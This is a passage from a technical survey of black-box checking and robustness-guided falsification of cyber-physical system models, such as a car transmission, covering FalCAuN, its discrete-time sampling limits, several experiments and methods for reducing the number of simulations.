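FalCAuN checks the requirement in discrete time, using only the readings at the steps. At the competition's sampling rate, a 2-second step means it uses one reading in every 200. Suppose the car is doing 119 at 18 seconds, 120.5 at 19 seconds and 119.5 at 20 seconds. It has broken the speed limit of 120, but the readings at 18 and 20 seconds are both below the limit, so FalCAuN counts the run as passing.

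Requirements with "eventually" have the opposite problem. If the car has to do something at some point and does it only between two readings, the tester reports a violation that never happened. Testing the predicted violation on the real system does not prevent this, because FalCAuN reads the result through the same coarse samples.

This has happened in the competition. Its organisers use a validator that reruns the submitted inputs and checks them against an independent implementation of the requirements. In the benchmark with five cars in a line, the tester drives the first car and the other four follow automatically. Requirement CC4 says that for every moment in the first 65 seconds, there must be a five-second stretch, starting within the next 30 seconds, in which the last two cars stay at least 8 units apart. Khandait and colleagues (2024) report in *ARCH-COMP 2024* that FalCAuN found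 a violation in four of ten trials, and the validator confirmed none of them. In 2026 FalCAuN reported violations in all ten trials, and again the validator did not confirm the result. The organisers attribute such validation failures to discrete time and call them "to some degree, expected". CC4 can be violated, since other tools have found inputs that the validator accepted.

For example, suppose the distance between the last two cars follows a pattern that repeats every 10 seconds. It starts at 7, is above 8 from the first second to the ninth, and returns to 7 at the tenth. The distance stays above 8 for eight seconds in every cycle, so the run satisfies CC4. FalCAuN samples the distance every 5 seconds and gets 7, 9, 7, 9 and so on. In these samples, a five-second stretch above 8 requires two consecutive readings above 8, which never occur, so the run appears to violate CC4.

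Testers can remove these false alarms with little computation by scoring the simulator's full output once before they report a violation, which is essentially what the validator does. A violation that falls between readings is harder to handle because it leaves the tester with no suspicious run to recheck.

Some requirements have time windows too short for any practical step. The competition's engine benchmark defines a sudden rise as the throttle going from below 8.8 to above 40 within 0.05 seconds. Capturing this would require steps of at most 0.05 seconds, so a 50-second run would need at least 1,000 steps. FalCAuN's shortest step in the competition is 0.5 seconds, and Khandait and colleagues state that the tool cannot handle such requirements. Four of the ten car requirements concern gear changes and contain a window from 0.001 to 0.1 seconds, and the results tables have no FalCAuN entry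 for any of them.

Waga's 2020 experiments avoided the difficulty by writing a gear requirement in steps. If the car is in a new gear at the next step, it must stay in that gear for one, two or three more steps. FalCAuN found violations of all twelve versions. But a car that changes up and back down between two readings satisfies this requirement and violates the competition's.

FalCAuN can partly fix this mismatch by keeping the highest and lowest values that a signal took between two steps and comparing them with the thresholds. In the speeding example, the highest value since the last step is 120.5, so the tester detects the violation even though neither reading shows it. According to Khandait and colleagues, this prevents the mismatch as long as the requirement has no nested temporal operators.

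CC4 nests three temporal operators. It requires that, at every moment, a five-second stretch in which the distance never falls below 8 begins within the next 30 seconds. In the example with the repeating distance, the lowest value is 7 in every 5-second interval, because the cars are too close together at the start or end of each one. The distance is acceptable from the first second to the ninth, but that stretch does not fully cover either of the two intervals it overlaps. The minimum shows that the distance fell below 8 during an interval but omits the time at which this happened, which CC4 depends on.

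## How does a measure of near-failure guide the search?

Once the hypothesis satisfies the requirement, the tester has to find an input on which the hypothesis and the system disagree, and the hypothesis doesn't show where to look. The tests of Vasilevskii and Chow need a bound on the number of states, which nobody has for a simulated car, so testers usually run random input words. These cover the input space evenly, so they seldom hit a disagreement that only a few inputs trigger. Waga proposed steering the search with robustness, a score that falls below zero when a run violates the requirement, and called the method robustness-guided equivalence testing.

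### Why a near-failure is a good place to look

Suppose the real system can violate the requirement φ, but the model checker has shown that the hypothesis cannot. On any input word that makes the real system violate φ, the hypothesis produces outputs that satisfy φ, so the two disagree on that word. The tester can therefore search for violations on the real system, and any violation it finds can also be used to correct the hypothesis.

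This argument covers only inputs that violate φ. The search spends most of its time on inputs that only come close to violating it, and Waga uses the word "heuristic" for those cases. If the requirement is "speed always below 120" and the output symbols record only whether the speed is below 120, a run that peaks at 119 produces the same symbols as one that peaks at 60. The faster run is no more likely to be a disagreement, but it is useful to the search because a small change to it might push the speed past 120.

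The argument also assumes that the system can fail. If it can't, the search still concentrates on runs close to the limit, although the remaining disagreements may be elsewhere.

Even when a failure exists, the score may not fall gradually on the way to it. For the heater whose cut-off works twice and then fails, the score could be how many more H's in a row a run would need to break "never three H in a row". Any word with two requests in a row scores 1, and so does a word of eight requests, which is one step from the failure. The score doesn't reflect how many cut-offs the controller has used up, so a search guided by it does no better than trying random words.

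Requirements that combine different signals cause another difficulty, which *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) calls the scale problem. Suppose that at every moment either the engine must be below 4,000 revolutions per minute or the speed must be above 50. If the engine is at 3,700 and the speed is 70, the margins are 300 and 20, and the score for "or" is the larger margin, 300. If the speed drops to 55, the system is closer to a violation, but the score is still 300. If the engineer measures the engine in thousands of revolutions, the margins at a speed of 70 become 0.3 and 20, and the score depends on the speed instead of the engine. The choice of units can therefore affect how well the search works.

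### Scoring a run that has stopped

Waga's interval for a finite run is the robust satisfaction interval, which Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*. For a requirement φ and a finite run σ, the interval is

[ inf ρ(φ, σ·σ′), sup ρ(φ, σ·σ′) ],

where σ′ ranges over every possible continuation. The lower end is the score under the worst continuation and the upper end the score under the best. If the upper end is negative, nothing that happens later can save the run. If the lower end is positive, nothing can spoil it. When zero lies strictly between them, the outcome is still open.

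For an "always" requirement, each new reading can only lower the upper end of the interval. Suppose instead that, under an "eventually" requirement, the speed must exceed 60 at one of the first five readings. The first three are 20, 45 and 52, so their margins are −40, −15 and −8. The other two margins could be anything from minus infinity to plus infinity. The margin of an "eventually" requirement is the largest of the individual margins, so it lies between −8 and plus infinity. If the last two readings are 57 and 55, the interval shrinks to the single number −3 and the run has failed.

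Deshmukh and colleagues fill in unseen readings with the known range of the signal, so if the car could not exceed 160, the upper end after three readings would be 100. They use the interval to stop a simulation as soon as the verdict is certain, which cut simulation time by 10 to 20% in most of their experiments. Waga assumes no range and ranks runs by the upper end of the interval, which his search minimises. This matches the model checker LTSmin, which treats a finite run as satisfying φ as long as some continuation could satisfy it. But with no assumed range, a run shorter than the deadline in an "eventually" requirement scores plus infinity, which gives the search no guidance.

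Because it is impossible to try every continuation, Waga computes the interval piece by piece, applying the usual min and max rules to both ends. The result can be wider than the true interval. If the requirement were that the next reading be both below 50 and above 60, the true upper end would be −5, since a speed of 55 misses each condition by 5. The piecewise calculation gives plus infinity, because it treats the two comparisons as if they applied to different readings. This error is harmless at the upper end, where the computed value is never below the true one, so a negative score always means a real violation. The lower end, which the search never uses, is less reliable. For "the next reading is above 50 or below 60", which always holds, the calculation gives minus infinity. A negative lower end therefore does not prove that some continuation fails, although a corollary in Waga's paper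 states that it does.

### One round of the search

The search starts with a set of random input words of equal length. The tester runs each word on the real system and compares the output symbols with those of the hypothesis. If the outputs differ for any word, the equivalence test returns that word and stops. Otherwise, the tester builds a new set from the words with the lowest robustness and repeats the comparison until it finds a disagreement or runs out of time.

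Robustness therefore has no effect on a test that succeeds with its first set of random words. This is likely to be common early in learning, when the hypothesis is crude. Waga allows each new equivalence test to start from the words that the previous one ended with, so that progress towards low robustness isn't lost when the hypothesis changes.

He tried two ways of building the next set. Hill climbing makes 60 copies of each current word and changes one random position in each copy to a random symbol. It runs the copies and keeps the five with the lowest robustness. With five words in the set, a round takes 300 simulations. FalCAuN also lets the user cap the total number of tests and choose whether to restart from fresh random words, according to its documentation page *Class AbstractSelectEQOracle*.

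Hill climbing works when single changes lower the score. If the requirement is a speed limit and the word contains a step on the brake, replacing that step with full throttle usually makes the car faster and lowers the score. The search gets stuck when two changes have to happen together. One of Waga's requirements is that, at every step, the engine must be below 4,700 revolutions per minute or, at the next step, above 600. A violation needs a very high reading followed at once by a very low one. If the engine stays around 2,650, both margins are 2,050 at every step, so the score is 2,050. Raising one reading to 4,500 or lowering one reading doesn't reduce the score, because the other reading in the pair still has a margin of 2,050.

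The genetic algorithm keeps 150 words and combines them. It chooses parents by tournament selection, which FalCAuN's *Enum Class GASelectionKind* describes as drawing a few words at random and taking the best of them. A mediocre word can still become a parent if it meets weak competition, which keeps variety in the set. Two parents then exchange symbols position by position. Let e stand for full throttle, a for no pedal and b for the brake, and suppose the parents are

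- e e a e b a
- a e e b e e

The two parents differ in five places, so they can be mixed in 32 ways, one of which is e e e e e e, full throttle throughout. Hill climbing would need three separate improvements to reach it from the first parent. Finally, the algorithm gives each symbol a 1% chance of mutation, which affects about a quarter of 30-symbol words in each round.

### Comparing the machine and the system directly

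In the talk that presented the method, Waga says the search for a disagreement could instead maximise the difference between the physical system's output and the Mealy machine's, but warns that this might create more local maxima because the system's output is continuous and the machine's is not.

Suppose a hypothesis reports the speed in three bands, 0 to 40, 40 to 80 and 80 to 120, and is always right. To measure a difference, the tester has to give each band a number, such as its midpoint (20, 60 or 100). The gap between the real speed and the midpoint is 0 at a speed of 20, 20 at 40, 0 at 60 and 20 again at 80. A search that starts from a run at speed 30 and maximises the gap will settle at 40, where the hypothesis is correct. The robustness of "speed always below 120" has no such local optima, because it falls steadily from 90 to 0 as the speed rises from 30 to 120. If the tester compares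 symbols instead of numbers, the difference is zero until the search has already found a disagreement, so it gives the search no guidance.

Robustness-guided testing uses only the real system's score, and the hypothesis is used only to check whether a word counts as a disagreement. Waga presents the extra local maxima as a potential problem, but his experiments did not include a direct comparison, so their practical effect is unknown.

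### Many requirements, one machine

A model checker can test a learned machine against any requirement whose thresholds appear among its output symbols. Waga's algorithm for a list of requirements therefore uses one machine for all of them:

1. The learner builds a first hypothesis.
2. The model checker checks the hypothesis against every requirement that has no confirmed violation yet. The tester runs each predicted violation on the real system. A confirmed one goes into the results, and its requirement leaves the list. A spurious one is a disagreement, so the learner corrects the hypothesis and this step starts again.
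3. If the hypothesis satisfies all the remaining requirements, the tester runs an equivalence test for each in turn, guided by the robustness of that requirement. The first disagreement goes to the learner, and the algorithm returns to step 2.
4. If no test finds a disagreement, the algorithm stops and reports the violations it has.

A disagreement found while looking for a violation of one requirement corrects the machine for all of them.

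### The 2020 experiment

Waga tested the method on the car transmission model. He used seven families of requirements, five from earlier work by other researchers and two of his own. Each family is one formula with different numbers filled in.

The black-box checker used the four input symbols and 30-step words described earlier, and it had four hours in total for each family. Waga compared it with Breach running a single optimiser, CMA-ES, which repeatedly samples inputs from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts the distribution towards the best ones. Waga chose CMA-ES because Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini had reported that it outperformed Breach's other optimisers. Breach also divided its input signals into 30 segments but could choose any real value for each, and it had 15 minutes per requirement. Waga ran everything ten times on a small rented server with two virtual processors.

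The table gives the average number of requirements for which each method found a violation. "Random words", "hill climbing" and "genetic" are black-box checkers that differ only in their equivalence test. Plain random sampling does no learning and shows how hard the requirements are.

| Requirement | Versions | Plain random sampling | Random words | Hill climbing | Genetic | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
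| 1. Speed always below a limit (100 to 120) | 9 | 5.7 | 8.8 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 2. In third gear, speed above a limit (20 to 30) | 5 | 0 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 3. Speed leaves a narrow band at some point in a window | 8 | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 4. Speed below one limit up to step 26, or above another at step 28 | 9 | 0.6 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| 5. Engine below a high limit, or above a low limit one step later | 6 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
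| 6. From a low speed, the car stays below a higher one for some steps | 36 | 30.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| 7. A newly engaged gear stays engaged for one to three steps | 12 | 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| All seven | 85 | 38.7 | 76.8 | 73.9 | 77.8 | 64.6 |

The genetic variant found at least as many violations as any other method in every family, and 13 more than Breach overall. The variant with random words found 12 more than Breach without using robustness, so most of the advantage comes from learning a machine or from the small set of input symbols. Guidance by robustness added one violation out of 85, and nearly all of that gain was in family 4. Guidance could also do harm. In family 5, hill climbing found about half of the violations, while random words found all of them. The reason may be the steady engine described above, where no single change lowers the score.

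Waga attributes Breach's weaker results to the shape of the score. In family 2, the score barely changes while the car is in any gear other than third, because gears are whole numbers. CMA-ES stops when the score is flat, as if it had reached a local optimum. In family 4, the car must be fast early on and then slow down abruptly just before step 28, so different parts of the input have to do opposite things. A search over a few symbols can change one step to braking without changing the rest of the input.

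Another possible explanation is that all four symbols are at the ends of the throttle and brake ranges. If this car's failures mostly need the pedals fully pressed or fully released, a tool restricted to those settings has a large advantage over one that must find them in a space of 60 real numbers. Giving Breach the same four settings would have separated the effect of learning from that of the restriction, but Waga did not report such a run. Even with the restriction, the black-box checkers violated all eight versions in family 3, which requires holding the speed inside a band 4 or 10 units wide for many steps.

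The time budgets also differed. Breach had 15 minutes per requirement, which came to 135 minutes for family 4 and 90 for family 5, while the black-box checkers had 240. The genetic variant needed 163 and 134 minutes on average for the violations it found in those families, more than Breach's total budget. However, more time might not have helped Breach much, because it took only about two minutes per violation found in family 5 and a few seconds in family 2. In those families it either succeeded quickly or not at all. Family 7 is the fairest win for black-box checking, because all three variants found all 12 violations in under two minutes on average.

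### Time as requirements multiply

Waga tested how the methods scale by running subsets of family 6 with 2, 4, 8, 12 and 18 versions, as well as all 36. The times are the average minutes each method took to reach the violations it found.

| Versions | Plain random sampling finds | Random words | Hill climbing | Genetic | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
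| 8 | 6.1 | 141.8 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| 12 | 9.0 | 288.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| 18 | 12.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 12.5 |
| 36 | 30.0 | 5.6 | 12.2 | 8.0 | 36.3 |

For up to 18 versions, the genetic variant and hill climbing take about the same time regardless of the number of requirements, while Breach's time grows roughly in proportion to that number because it starts again for each requirement. Once the learned machine is accurate enough, the model checker finds violations of several requirements one after another, and each takes one simulation to confirm.

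These requirements are easy to violate, though. Plain random sampling violated 30 of the 36, so this comparison is mainly about speed. The times also leave out the five requirements that no method violated, perhaps because the car always satisfies them. A tester would spend time on those too, not knowing in advance that the search would fail. At 15 minutes each, they would have added at most 75 minutes to Breach's time, while the black-box checkers used up their four hours.

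The two large figures for random words come from rare bad runs. With 8 versions, this variant found 7.2 violations on average with a standard deviation of 2.4, which is possible over ten runs only if nine found all eight violations and one found none. The same calculation gives the same pattern for 12 versions. The genetic variant had no such failures in any of the subsets, which is better evidence for guiding the search by robustness than the averages in the first table. However, the average of 288 minutes is impossible if every run stopped at the 240-minute limit, so either some runs went past the limit or the recorded time includes something the limit did not.

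Waga measured running time, not the number of simulations. He justifies the method by the need to limit runs on slow simulators, but the transmission model is fast. On a driving simulator, the genetic algorithm's extra computation would hardly matter but the number of runs would, and running time on a fast model is a poor guide to that number. The experiment also covers only one physical system and one rival optimiser. The equivalence test has remained the slow part, as Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga (2021) note in *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications*.

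### Reusing a finished machine

The largest machines, those for the full family 6, had about 1,900 states. Family 7 needed about 20, family 3 about 200 and family 4 about 1,350. Waga considers the larger machines too big for a person to inspect. He also questions how faithful they are, because the search concentrates on inputs with low robustness and may leave the machines wrong about other inputs.

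He tested this by checking the ten machines that the genetic variant had learned from the full family 6 against four requirements they had not been built for. All four use speed thresholds from family 6 (40, 50, 60 and 90). The machines' output symbols contain no other speeds, so the machines could not have predicted anything about a limit of 100. For each predicted violation, he ran the input once on the real model, with no further learning.

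| New requirement | Machines predicting a violation | Confirmed on the real model | Average robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed always below 90 | 10 | 5 | 1.10 |
| Below 90 up to step 26, or above 40 at step 28 | 4 | 0 | 4.19 |
| Below 90 up to step 26, or above 50 at step 28 | 10 | 0 | 3.80 |
| Below 90 up to step 26, or above 60 at step 28 | 10 | 0 | 3.24 |

Only 5 of the 34 predictions were correct, all for the simplest requirement. The wrong ones were close. In the last three rows, the score is the larger of two margins, so a score of about 4 means the car came within about 4 units of breaking both halves of the requirement. Waga calls these near violations and concludes that the machines are rough approximations of the car.

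A spurious prediction still helps the learner by revealing a disagreement between the machine and the system in a region that matters for the new requirement. During a normal search the learner uses this disagreement at once, so one machine can be used for a whole list of requirements even though a finished machine predicts badly on its own. Waga suggested starting the search for a new requirement from the old machine, hoping it would need only slight corrections, but left that to future work. A rough machine that places the car within 4 units of a violation would also give hill climbing or a genetic algorithm a much better starting point than random words.

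## What else reduces the number of simulations?

Robustness helps choose better inputs for the equivalence test, but each test still takes many runs of the real system. Two of the ideas below shift work from these runs to the model checker, which takes much less computation. Another shrinks the learned machine by hiding details that the requirement doesn't depend on.

### Checking every hypothesis

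Most users of black-box checking run the model checker only once, on the finished state machine, and Pellen and colleagues measured the downside of this. They collected 77 state machines that other researchers had learned from real software, and simulated each one as a system under test. The collection came with requirements, and contains 310 pairs of a system and a requirement it violates.

Of the 77 systems, 47 implement network protocols, such as SSH for remote login, DTLS for encrypted traffic and Bluetooth Low Energy. The other 30 are models of controller software from the company ASML, which the organisers of the 2019 RERS challenge, a competition for verification tools, turned into benchmarks. None of the 77 is a neural controller or has real-valued signals. Simulating stored models made a large experiment possible. Learning one SSH server took two days with the real program, but takes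 about 40 seconds with its stored model.

Pellen and colleagues compared black-box checking with learning the complete machine first and then model-checking it. They used the same learner and partly random equivalence test for both methods and repeated every experiment with 50 random seeds. Full learning succeeded on 32 of the 65 systems in which black-box checking found a violation. The last two columns of the table cover only those 32 systems, which contain 118 of the violations.

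| Group | Systems | Average states | Violations | Queries needed, as a share of full learning (average) | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth | 8 | 7.6 | 1 | 12% | 12% |
| SSH, older versions | 3 | 42 | 6 | under 1% | under 1% |
| SSH, newer versions | 3 | 33.7 | 11 | 3% | 12% |
| DTLS clients | 16 | 84.6 | 66 | 2% | 19% |
| DTLS servers | 17 | 90.7 | 44 | 5% | 53% |
| RERS controllers | 30 | 432.7 | 182 | 3% | 7% |

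Averaged over the 118 violations, black-box checking needed 3% of the queries that full learning needed. It took about 4,000 queries per violation, against about 252,000 for full learning. On a simulator that needs 50 seconds per run, that means two days instead of nearly five months. Meinke and Sindhu had earlier reported 0.003% to 7% of the time for a single lift, so the result fits the little evidence there was.

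The saving is so large because a crude machine is usually enough to predict a violation. The hypotheses averaged 17 states when the violations were found, while the real systems averaged 210. The largest system had 3,966 states, and hypotheses with about 14 states were enough to show that it breaks 5 of its 17 requirements.

Black-box checking also worked where full learning did not finish. For the RERS controllers, Pellen and colleagues report that it found 96% of the violations. That figure counts a violation as found if any of the 50 runs found it. A single run found 278 of the 310 violations on average, and since all the misses were in the RERS group, it found about 150 of the 182 there, or 82%. A tester who runs the tool once should expect the lower number. (An earlier preprint of the study, by Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for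 Fast Bug Detection*, gives 3.4% and 94% in place of 3% and 96%.)

When the system satisfies its requirements, black-box checking loses most of its advantage over full learning. For 43 systems that satisfy at least one requirement and that full learning could handle, black-box checking took 120,833 queries on average to finish and full learning took 121,945. On one system black-box checking took 17% more, because a spurious prediction changes the hypothesis and therefore the rest of the search. Both averages would be higher in practice, because the experimenters knew the true machine and stopped as soon as the hypothesis matched it. A tester with a real black box can't tell when the hypothesis is correct and has to keep testing. With the real SSH server, testing a final hypothesis took about half of the two days.

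The runtime monitor gave a smaller saving. Pellen and colleagues repeated the experiments without it and found the same 304 violations as the 50 monitored runs combined. The monitor reduced the number of queries per violation by 21% on average, but a few violations took up to 25% more queries with it. This can happen because the tester drops a requirement once the monitor has caught a violation of it. The model checker then stops producing spurious predictions for that requirement, which might have corrected the hypothesis.

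Pellen and colleagues also measured how much the learned machine contributes by comparing black-box checking, on 48 of the violations, with a tester that builds no model of the system. This tester chooses random inputs, remembers which sequences it has already tried, and checks the outputs against the requirement. Given ten times as many tests as black-box checking had needed, it found 32 of the violations, only 17 of them with every seed. Black-box checking found all 48 every time. On the 32 that both found, black-box checking used about 1,200 input steps on average and the random tester used 127,000.

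All 48 violations in the comparison were ones that black-box checking finds with low or moderate effort, which worked in its favor. The method's lead also depends on whether effort is measured in steps or runs. Its runs are short, around six steps each, and it often needed more of them than the random tester to find violations close to the start. The ratio of its runs to the random tester's, averaged over the violations, was about nine. Steps are the better measure for a physical simulation, because computing time grows with simulated time, unless starting each run is slow.

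For simulated physical systems, the 3% figure doesn't offer a further saving, because FalCAuN already model-checks every hypothesis and nobody testing a car model would wait for a complete machine that may not exist. The more useful result is that very small, incorrect machines are enough to find real faults. But the RERS organisers generated the requirements automatically from the systems, so they may be easier or harder to violate than those an engineer would write.

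### Model-checking a stricter requirement

Trying a predicted violation takes one simulation, while a single round of equivalence testing can take hundreds. In the ordinary loop, however, the model checker predicts no more violations once the hypothesis satisfies the requirement φ. Shijubo and colleagues therefore also check the hypothesis against a stronger formula ψ, chosen so that every run that satisfies ψ also satisfies φ. A hypothesis that satisfies φ may still violate ψ, in which case the model checker supplies an input worth simulating.

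They generate the stronger formulas by rewriting φ according to fixed rules, including these:

| Part of the original | Stronger replacement |
|---|---|
| p or q | p and q |
| eventually p | always p |
| p at some point in the first 10 steps | p at some point in the first 5 steps |
| p until q | always p, and q again and again |
| p throughout steps 2 to 5 | p throughout steps 1 to 29 |

To make a formula stricter, the program shrinks the window of an "eventually" or widens the window of an "always". Between "eventually p" and "always p", it can also try two intermediate formulas, "p again and again" and "p from some point on". When it changes a window, it halves the distance to the original at each attempt, so the formulas get closer together near the original. For "p throughout steps 2 to 5" in runs of up to 30 steps, it starts with all steps and later tries steps 2 to 17, 2 to 11, 2 to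 8 and 2 to 6. The rules guarantee that the stricter formula ψ implies the original φ, although Shijubo and colleagues state their theorem the other way round, evidently by mistake.

The changed loop works as follows once a hypothesis has passed φ:

1. The program picks a few of the strongest formulas still on its list, and the model checker checks the hypothesis against each in turn.
2. If the hypothesis satisfies ψ, the program moves on to the next formula.
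3. If it violates ψ, the tester runs the predicted violation on the real system. If the real system does not violate ψ, the hypothesis was wrong. The input is a disagreement, and the learner uses it to correct the machine, which goes back to the check against φ.
4. If the real system violates ψ as predicted, ψ was too strong. The program deletes it from the list and moves on.
5. If none of the chosen formulas yields a disagreement, the tester falls back on the equivalence test.

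Suppose φ requires a car to reach third gear within its first ten steps, and the hypothesis always does. One stronger formula allows only six steps. The model checker finds an input on which the hypothesis reaches third gear at step nine, and the tester runs that input on the car. If the car reaches third gear at step four, one simulation has shown that the hypothesis is wrong about gear changes. If the car also takes until step nine, the run gives the learner no new information. The program then discards the six-step formula and tries formulas that allow eight steps and then nine.

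The engineer never asked for ψ, so a violation of ψ on the real system is not a failure. The stronger formulas only help to correct the machine. A formula that is far too strong wastes only one simulation before it is discarded. However, the model checker has to process every formula, and a requirement with many temporal operators can produce a very large number of them.

Stronger formulas do not help find the fault in the heater controller whose cut-off works twice and then fails. "Never three H in a row" means that at every step the output is L now, or L at the next step, or L at the one after. Changing one "or" to "and" gives two stronger formulas: "L now, and L at one of the next two steps" and "L now, or L at both of the next two steps". The three-state hypothesis violates the first on the input b and the second on bb. The real controller does too, because the hypothesis is correct on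 every input shorter than nine steps. Both formulas are therefore removed from the list, and the equivalence test still has to find the fault. Stronger formulas expose the hypothesis's errors about behavior close to violating the requirement, but a fault that appears only after a long, specific input sequence may not cause any such errors.

Shijubo and colleagues tested the method on the car transmission, using the four input symbols from Waga's experiments and one-second steps. They compared FalCAuN with and without the method, using the genetic algorithm for equivalence tests in both cases. They ran each version 50 times on each of the five requirements, with a limit of four hours per run.

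| Requirement | Simulations, FalCAuN alone | Simulations, with stronger formulas | Minutes, FalCAuN alone | Minutes, with stronger formulas | Runs out of time, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Speed below 100 up to step 26, or above 75 at step 28 | 9,471 | 6,665 | 26.7 | 19.3 | 0, 0 |
| B. Always: engine below 4,770, or above 600 one step later | 27,363 | 19,066 | 78.7 | 54.9 | 13, 5 |
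| C. Always: engine below 4,775, or fourth gear now or within two steps | 6,306 | 6,069 | 17.4 | 16.4 | 1, 1 |
| D. Always: gear above second, or first gear until the speed exceeds 30 | 2,323 | 957 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0, 0 |
| E. Always: within three steps, engine below 4,000 or speed above 100 | 2,003 | 1,785 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 0, 0 |

The time saved ranges from 5% for C and E to 66% for D. The gains for C and E are too small to count as evidence. Individual runs of C varied by 19 to 26 minutes around the average, so a one-minute difference between two sets of 50 runs could easily be chance, and the same is true of E. The gains for A, B and D are well beyond what chance would be likely to produce. The averages for B must leave out the runs that timed out, since thirteen runs of 240 minutes would have produced a much wider spread than the 58 minutes reported, so they understate the benefit. If each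 timed-out run counts as 240 minutes, the averages become about 121 minutes for FalCAuN alone and 73 with stronger formulas.

Shijubo and colleagues attribute the differences to the shape of the formulas. Requirement D contains an "until", and the rules turn it into only four stronger formulas, which guided the learner well. Most of the stronger versions of C can fail only if the engine is fast and the car is outside fourth gear at almost the same time, which is nearly as hard to achieve as violating C itself. Requirement E is already easy to violate, and the extra model checking offset part of the benefit, so simulations fell by 11% but time by only 5%. The 11% reduction, if real, would matter more on a slower simulator.

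Even the best case in the table needs nearly a thousand simulations, and B needs about 19,000. At 50 seconds per simulation, these would take 13 hours and 11 days respectively.

### Merging outputs that the requirement cannot tell apart

The learner separates two states even if the difference between them doesn't matter for the requirement, and every extra state requires more queries. FalCAuN already merges some output cells for this reason. *Efficient Black-Box Checking with Specification-Guided Abstraction* (Matsumoto, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025) builds a learning method on the same principle. If the requirement is "eventually r", all that matters about an output is whether it contains r, so all outputs with r can become one symbol and all outputs without it another.

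"Eventually p or eventually q" works in a similar way. At each step the system can output neither fact, p alone, q alone, or both, which makes four symbols. A run satisfies the requirement exactly when at least one step has p or q, so exchanging any of the last three symbols for another never changes the verdict. Those three can therefore merge into "at least one". For a system that has a single input and alternates between outputting p alone and q alone, the learner needs two states with the original four symbols. After merging, every output is "at least one", and one state is enough. The same merging is valid if both halves have a deadline of ten steps, which turns the formula into a safety requirement.

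Matsumoto and colleagues prove that the original Mealy machine satisfies the requirement exactly when the merged one does, so the tester can model-check the smaller machine and get the same answer. Their learner treats interchangeable outputs as equal when it compares rows of its table. Existing learning algorithms therefore carry over and produce the merged machine directly, without learning the larger one first. The theorem does not guarantee that the hypothesis matches the system, so the tester still has to look for disagreements between the two.

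On the car transmission, merging made the search faster for some requirements and slower for others, although a smaller machine should need fewer simulations. A plausible cause of the slower cases is the kind of requirement that testers use most, such as "always p or q". For this requirement, merging leaves two symbols, "fine" when at least one of p and q holds and "broken" when neither does. Until a run breaks the requirement, the learner receives only "fine", so it builds a one-state machine that always outputs "fine". The model checker finds no violation in that machine, and the first disagreement that the equivalence test finds is already a violation of the requirement, so the learned machine did not help find it.

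An input violates "p or q" only if it makes both parts false at once, so it helps the learner to know which parts the input has already made false. Matsumoto and colleagues therefore propose disjunct-sensitive abstraction, which preserves the truth of each part of an "or" and merges only the facts within a part. For example, one of their requirements for the car is that at every step, either the speed is below 105 and the gear is below third, or the engine speed is below 4,650. The abstraction merges the facts about speed and gear but keeps the fact about engine speed separate.

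| Merging | What the learner receives at each step | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| None | whether each of the three comparisons holds | 8 |
| Partial | whether the speed-and-gear part holds, and whether the engine part holds | 4 |
| Full | whether the requirement holds at this step | 2 |

With four symbols, the learner can find one input that takes the car out of the speed-and-gear part and another that takes the engine above its limit. The model checker can then look for a way to combine them in the learned machine. With two symbols, both inputs produce the same output as standing still. Matsumoto and colleagues tested the methods on this requirement and on two families of requirements about engine speed in first gear and car speed in third. Partial merging improved the checking times. For "always p or q", where each part is a single fact, partial merging keeps all four symbols, so it doesn't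 help the learner.

### Using the savings together

Checking every hypothesis is easy to combine with the other ideas. FalCAuN does it by default, so both columns of the experiment by Shijubo and colleagues include it, and the time they saved was in addition to any saved by checking every hypothesis. A runtime monitor could be added too, because each trial of a stronger formula is a run of the real system, and the monitor could check that run against the original requirement without any extra simulation.

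Strengthening formulas can conflict with merging outputs. The rules turn "eventually p or eventually q" into "eventually p and eventually q", but the output of a fully merged machine shows only that at least one of the two occurred, so the model checker cannot evaluate the new formula on it. Partial merging avoids this because it preserves each part of the "or", which is all the model checker needs to evaluate the "and". Changes to time windows work even with full merging if they introduce no new facts. For example, "r within six steps" needs the same two symbols as "r within ten".

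The combined savings are harder to predict. Stronger formulas reduce the number of equivalence tests, and merging mainly reduces the membership queries between them, so in principle a search could benefit from both. However, both work through the learned machine, and neither helps when that machine provides no useful information, as when "speed always below 120" is tested alone. This formula has only two output symbols from the start, so there is nothing to merge, and it contains no "or", "until" or time window for the rules to rewrite.

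An engineer would probably strengthen that requirement by lowering the limit, for example to 110. The learner would then have to distinguish speeds between 110 and 120 from lower ones. This would add an output symbol and probably states, which undoes some of the simplification that merging aims for. But the model checker could predict how to reach 110, and the tester could search from there. Shijubo and colleagues leave changes to thresholds for future work.

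## How does it compare with optimisation-based tools?

Few falsification tools build a state machine. Most use an optimiser that proposes new inputs based on the robustness of earlier ones. *PSY-TaLiRo* (Thibeault, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes a toolbox for this kind of search in which the user can replace the optimiser without changing the rest. These tools differ mainly in how they choose the next input. Each attempt takes one simulation, so researchers compare tools by the number of simulations they need.

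### How the rivals choose the next input

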